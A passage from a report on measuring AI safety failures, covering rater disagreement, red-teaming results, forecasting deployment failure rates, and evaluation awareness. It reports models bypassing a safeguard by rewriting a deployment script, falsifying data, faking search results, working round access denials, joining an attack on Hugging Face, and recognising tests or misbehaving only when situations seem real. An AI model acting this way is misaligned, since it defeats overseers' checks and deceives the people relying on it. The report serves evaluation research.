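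Neither study reports how much of the disagreement is error. Oesterling and colleagues also kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some apparent differences of opinion may be careless work. A tester could partly check this by having people rate the same conversation again some weeks later. Random slips would often change, while sincere opinions should mostly stay the same. But a rater who had misunderstood the task would probably repeat the mistake, so the tester would also have to ask how each rater understood the task.

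### Two raters out of five

Suppose five raters read the article about the library closing, and two call it harmful. The article is not a failure under majority vote, but it is if one objection is enough. If the score is the share of raters who objected, the article counts as 0.4 of a failure.

The choice can greatly affect a safety-tuned model's failure rate. The table shows a made-up test of 1,000 responses with five raters each.

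| Raters who say "harmful" | Responses | Failures by majority vote | Failures if any rater objects | Failures by share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 60 (6.0%) | 24 (2.4%) |

The same verdicts give a failure rate of 1.5% by majority vote, 2.4% by the share of raters who called each response harmful, and 6.0% if one rater's objection is enough. The choice of rule also affects whether an improvement is visible. If retraining replaced the 15 responses that two raters had called harmful with ones that nobody objected to, the majority-vote rate would stay at 1.5%, while the share-based rate would fall to 1.8% and the any-rater rate to 4.5%.

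Five raters are also a small sample of opinion. If 40% of all potential raters would object to the library article, a majority of another panel of five would object 32% of the time, and at least one member would object 92% of the time.

Majority vote works well against careless mistakes. If each rater has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable response, a majority of a five-rater panel would flag fewer than one in 10,000 acceptable responses. But 9.6% would be flagged by at least one of the five, and with 104 raters that figure would be 88%. A failure rate that counts every response flagged by any rater can't be interpreted unless the report gives the size of the panel.

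Majority vote works badly when only a few people can recognise the harm. If one potential rater in five understands a coded insult, a random panel of five has only about a 6% chance of having a majority who understand it, but a 67% chance of including at least one person who does. In that case, it makes more sense to treat a single objection as a reason to look again than to let the majority overrule it.

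The share of raters who object to a response keeps the most information and is probably the best single figure to report when people have different values. It estimates how often a rater from the same pool would object, so it changes if the tester recruits different people. It shouldn't be read as the probability that the response is harmful. If raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, none of the three rules solves the problem, and the tester should rewrite the instructions and relabel the disputed responses.

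Another approach, which Oesterling and colleagues suggest, is to add the rules distinctive of under-represented groups to those learned from the majority vote. This protects people whose concerns the majority overlooks. But an added rule can only increase the number of responses labelled unsafe, so a developer who trained a model on the result would risk more over-refusal.

### Failures that only a specialist can confirm

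Adding raters doesn't help if none of them can tell whether a response is dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers ask for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, but didn't know whether those workers could judge the answers. A layperson might well count confident but wrong instructions as a successful attack.

Cybersecurity has the further difficulty that defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, handles this. Its graders give each conversation two scores:

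- They first score the request, from the prompt alone. Oathout and colleagues explain that a harmless answer can make the prompt look innocent, while a dangerous answer can make the same prompt look malicious.
- They then score the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, whereas someone who gets working code only has to aim it.

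The two scores together determine the failure's severity. If a model writes a working scanner for a user who wants to check their own code, the severity is medium, but it becomes critical if the user has named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so an attacker can't avoid detection by asking for a tool in several harmless-looking pieces. Using separate scores should also prevent the mistake made in DICES, where safe responses were marked as unsafe because of what the user said.

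In September 2026, Scale AI sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The company published the results in November.

| Model | Prompts that produced a violation |
|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% |
| Best two closed frontier models | Under 1% |

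The company reported these figures itself, and a language model, not specialists, judged the responses. It counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose (meant for attack, not defence) and specific enough to act on. Ordinary judging errors could not easily explain a gap between 44% and under 1%. The lowest rates are less certain, because 1% of 1,849 is only about 18 responses, and a few false alarms would change the rate noticeably. A specialist could read all 18 responses to check them.

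The test used single prompts, but Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as attackers would use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. They want cybersecurity experts to judge whether what the agent built is dangerous. The percentages above don't measure that kind of risk.

Experts can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental-health requests. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm.

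Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities; under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Raters disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations than about responses on ADHD.

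The lowest figure was for how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another gave scores from 3 to 5. If a score of 2 or lower counted as a failure, the first would fail nearly every response and the second none. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a response deserved a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

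Random error can't explain a pattern this regular. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores gives a result none of them would endorse. That seems right for some of the disagreement, but this gap looks easier to close. Someone would have to decide whether the reminder is required, but once the rubric included that decision, the raters could apply the same rule.

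The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each view is in the profession. The paper first says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later says that higher harm scores mean more harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist also considered the responses more dangerous than the other two did.

### What people add to automated tests

People can notice failures that no one has listed. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort attacks into 20 topics, the reviewers often chose "Other".

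Expert testing can also measure the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, breaking one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking the other's. Success rates would not show this difference if experts eventually broke both models, because both rates would be 100%.

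Human studies can also test whether a response would help someone do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm compared with what conventional tools already allow. Measuring uplift requires people to attempt a task with and without the model, since labels on transcripts can only estimate it.

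Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers earned less than $2 per attack at the usual rate of pay. Rating by a large panel is much more expensive. The median rating in DICES took two minutes, so the 104 raters' verdicts on 350 conversations represent about 1,200 hours of work.

### The effect on the workers

Red teamers, like content moderators, repeatedly see disturbing material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* warns of lasting psychological symptoms, changes in people's beliefs, and higher risks of physical illness and substance abuse. Its evidence comes largely from research on moderators and other workers exposed to trauma, so the size of the risk for red teamers is uncertain.

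*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red teamers, unlike content moderators, role-play with the model and help create the distressing content. They may have to study a hate group to imitate it convincingly. According to *AURA* (2024), workers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output.

More encouragingly, Ganguli and colleagues found that their workers generally enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions. However, the well-being survey for reviewers was optional and went out after ten tasks, so it could have missed anyone who found the work upsetting and stopped early.

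Workers saw warnings in advance and could choose topics they felt able to handle, while reviewers could preview a harmful passage and skip the conversation. These protections are sensible, but they affect what gets tested. Child abuse, self-harm and human trafficking were among the less common topics in the sample, perhaps partly because workers avoided them. A program could write attacks on those topics instead, but people would still have to read some of the responses to check the judge.

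## Observation of deployed models: whether test results carry over

In every kind of study described so far, the researchers or their testers chose the inputs. After release, users choose them, and the failure rate may be quite different. Researchers can check for a difference in two main ways. They can compare test prompts with real ones, or they can predict a failure rate before release and measure it afterwards.

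### Benchmark prompts and ordinary queries

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and by comparing vectors that a neural network computes to represent meaning. By words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. By meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

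AdvBench and HarmBench do differ from real queries, but the gap is hard to interpret because real queries cover so many subjects that two random ones might be just as dissimilar. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them wouldn't produce a sample of real use.

Kaur's main argument doesn't depend on these figures. A perfect benchmark score puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. A model could refuse every request in AdvBench and still fail on a kind of question that users ask every day but AdvBench omits.

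The comparison also covers only ordinary use. AdvBench's prompts may be much like those real attackers write, as its designers intended, but LMSYS-Chat-1M can't show whether they are. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger.

### Hard cases and typical cases

Developers can build tests from their own users' conversations instead of using public benchmarks. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the harder set mentioned earlier, consist of difficult conversations of this kind. OpenAI described them as new in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It added a pilot test on representative conversations in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and repeated the test in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Results from the two kinds of test can differ widely, as they do for harassment.

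| Responses that broke the harassment policy | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Representative conversations (estimated) | 0.047% | 0.056% |

The rate on difficult conversations is more than 300 times as high for both models. Which model does better also depends on the test, although the small rise in the second row may not be meaningful. The two estimates used traffic from different periods, and OpenAI warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

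Using real conversations doesn't guarantee correct labels either. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content, scoring 0.868 compared with 0.943. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method behind the representative estimates is described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

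1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Have a judge model count the failures in each known category. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

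The researchers applied this to four GPT-5 model releases, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To protect privacy, they used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and other identifying information, and the researchers published only aggregate figures.

The sample also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. People planning misuse might well prefer a Temporary Chat or refuse to share their data, so the sample may contain too few attackers. Removing personal details can also affect the results. OpenAI suspects that it led the judge to wrongly flag some of GPT-5.5's responses as containing fabricated facts.

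### Forecasts and observed rates

The typical forecast was fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Most of the forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the observed rates, though they had updated their software after the model's release.

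In 13 cases where the rate of a failure changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, forecasts from replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. Predictions based on the difficult conversations were correct seven times, about as often as a coin toss would be. The sample is small, but seven out of 13 is a poor result for a test that OpenAI was using in its release decisions.

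A much simpler baseline did better by assuming that every failure would be as common in the new model as in the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that replaying won in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. But a baseline that assumes no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and a developer can't know before release which ones they will be.

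The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could remove much of the error.

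A forecast can match the observed failure rate and still be wrong, because both figures depend on the same judge. Suppose one in 100,000 responses is a failure, and the judge also wrongly flags 10 acceptable ones. The forecast and the observed rate would then both be about 11 in 100,000, or 11 times the true rate.

Outsiders can try the same method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for transcripts. The method was off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's recent data. With WildChat, it also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. This makes it useful to auditors without access to private logs, but nobody has shown that it works as well for other companies' models.

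### Failures that earlier tests missed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's tests before release had not covered it. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found the behaviour. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common failure that they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. It was designed to detect behaviours that occur in at least about one response in 33,000, so it could have missed rarer ones.

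Users' reactions are another source of unlabelled failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to read real conversations and infer from the user's response whether the assistant did something wrong. A user's annoyance can reveal a failure that no policy mentions. The method should work less well for misuse, because someone who gets the harmful help they wanted has no reason to complain.

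OpenAI has also measured how well its monitoring of coding agents would handle unfamiliar failures. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. For each known type of failure, the researchers removed its description from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on examples it had previously rated 3. It still gave 95% of them at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. So the monitor usually detected a problem, but most of these cases would not have reached a person under the normal review process. OpenAI says it is adding stages that escalate unusual cases with lower ratings.

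### Attacks the model has not trained on

Developers reuse published attacks as training data, so a model may pass a test because it has learned those particular attacks. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, for example, a model trained to refuse old attacks still often failed when the researchers ran a new search for attacks. Kaur recommends that developers report success rates for attack families they kept out of training, and how consistently the model handles different wordings of the same request.

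Developers have not always done this. OpenAI acknowledged that its prompt injection tests for GPT-5.4 came from the same data as the training examples, so they couldn't show whether the model would resist new attacks. (Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email.) By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the company had dropped these tests because recent models were passing them so reliably.

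OpenAI ran several kinds of held-out test on Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and the company reports high refusal rates. Astra also resisted adaptive, multi-turn attacks better than earlier models did, although the attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

Two tests of prompt injection suggest that some of the improvement is specific to the training attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. On indirect attacks from GPT-Red, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18 with Astra, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan, an outside company, tried 1,810 attacks from its own collection. The chance that an attack succeeded at least once in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and about a third of that, 8.5%, for Astra.

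Allowing 15 attempts makes the models look more alike, but probably not enough to explain the difference between the two tests' results. If attempts were independent, GPT-Red's rates would imply a 44% chance of success within 15 attempts before the improvement and a 3% chance after it, still a factor of 14. The tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a threefold improvement against an outsider's attacks is substantial, and it is the better guide to how Astra will handle attacks it hasn't seen.

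Another approach is to write a test after training has finished. OpenAI did this to test whether an agent respects an obstacle it meets while working, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have memorised that test, though its training may have included similar situations.

There is less evidence on paraphrases. The clearest still comes from an experiment by Angell and colleagues, in which rewording a request could make a harmful response much more likely. They tested only small open models, so the result may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

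### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses its title as the name for the difference between a model's behaviour when it recognises a test and its behaviour on the same task in what looks like real use. OpenAI says such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

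Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
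|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The separate copy seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Other models can also tell tests from deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test and deployment transcripts. The four open models each had a probability between 0.78 and 0.81 of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one, where guessing would give 0.5.

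Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. The rate of unprompted recognition varies widely:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential*.
- GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting.
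- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often on most safety tests as on deployment prompts. The exception was the jailbreak test.

Suppose a model fails only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises half of them. Its failure rate in use would then be double the measured rate. If it passed 1,000 runs, only the 500 it didn't recognise would be evidence of how it behaves in use, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. The 0.6% bound assumes that the model's output always shows when it has recognised a test. If it recognised every test but its output showed this in only half of them, the 1,000 passes would provide no evidence of how it behaves in use.

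Astra may have failed less often in Apollo's tests because it recognised them as tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra mentioned being tested in about half the runs. If it recognised the test only in those runs, recognition could have hidden about half the failures, which is far too few to explain a 200-fold difference. Recognition that Astra did not mention could explain more of the difference. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing lasted only three days.

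A misaligned model could pass tests without recognising them as tests. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a strategy in which such a model behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that the situation is real. A tester who searched the model's reasoning for suspicions about tests might find none.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, since it may behave carelessly if it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions. In some real security incidents, other companies' models wrongly concluded that they were in a simulation before doing something outside their assignment. A model that says a situation is fake may therefore behave the same way in a real one.

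Making tests more realistic helps, as the replayed conversations show, but it has limits. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the test environment from clues in the task. Testers can make the environment more realistic, but nobody yet gives models some dangerous tasks in practice, so a well-informed model given one would have good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

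### Bug bounties and incident reports

Companies learn about some failures from outsiders. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who find a failure and show how to reproduce it. A confirmed report proves that the failure exists and that someone outside the company could find it, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because people seldom report failed attempts. Three confirmed reports could come from 300 attempts or 300,000. A bounty with no confirmed reports is also hard to interpret, because few skilled people may have thought the prize was worth their time.

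Incident reports also can't establish how often models fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, or 58%, had joined the attack. That percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often agents behave this way, because the agents were exchanging messages, which makes the incident closer to one event than to 700, and because the figures leave out similar tests in which nothing happened.

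Incidents are most useful for suggesting what to test next. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in a part of the system they were not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

AISI built a related simulated test from other recent cases, in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra's perfect result on OpenAI's test therefore didn't carry over to another test of the same general failure, even though both tests drew on real incidents.

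### Changes in the model and changes in its users

Observed failure rates can change without any change in the model. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's failure rate often varied more from week to week than it changed when a new model replaced the old one. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, and some from what users asked. If failures become rarer after a release, the new model may be safer, or its users may be asking different things.

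To compare two models on the same requests, OpenAI gave 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work to both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with another model simulating their tools' responses. The monitor found serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when the researchers excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious failures than Sol.

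The tasks had to come from observation. In OpenAI's test of whether agents respect an automatic reviewer that blocks risky commands, Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer. However, one of the employees' tasks was to deploy an emergency change from code that nobody had reviewed. When a safeguard blocked the deployment, Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI could have invented a test for this situation only if it had thought of the situation first. Real use also shows how often such situations arise, which invented tests cannot.

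Observation is much weaker for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. An adversarial search might find such a failure before release, without harming a user.

Old conversations also don't include requests that people will make only once a model can handle them. If a new model is the first that can run a company's accounts unsupervised, users of its predecessor won't have asked for that, and testers will have to invent those requests.
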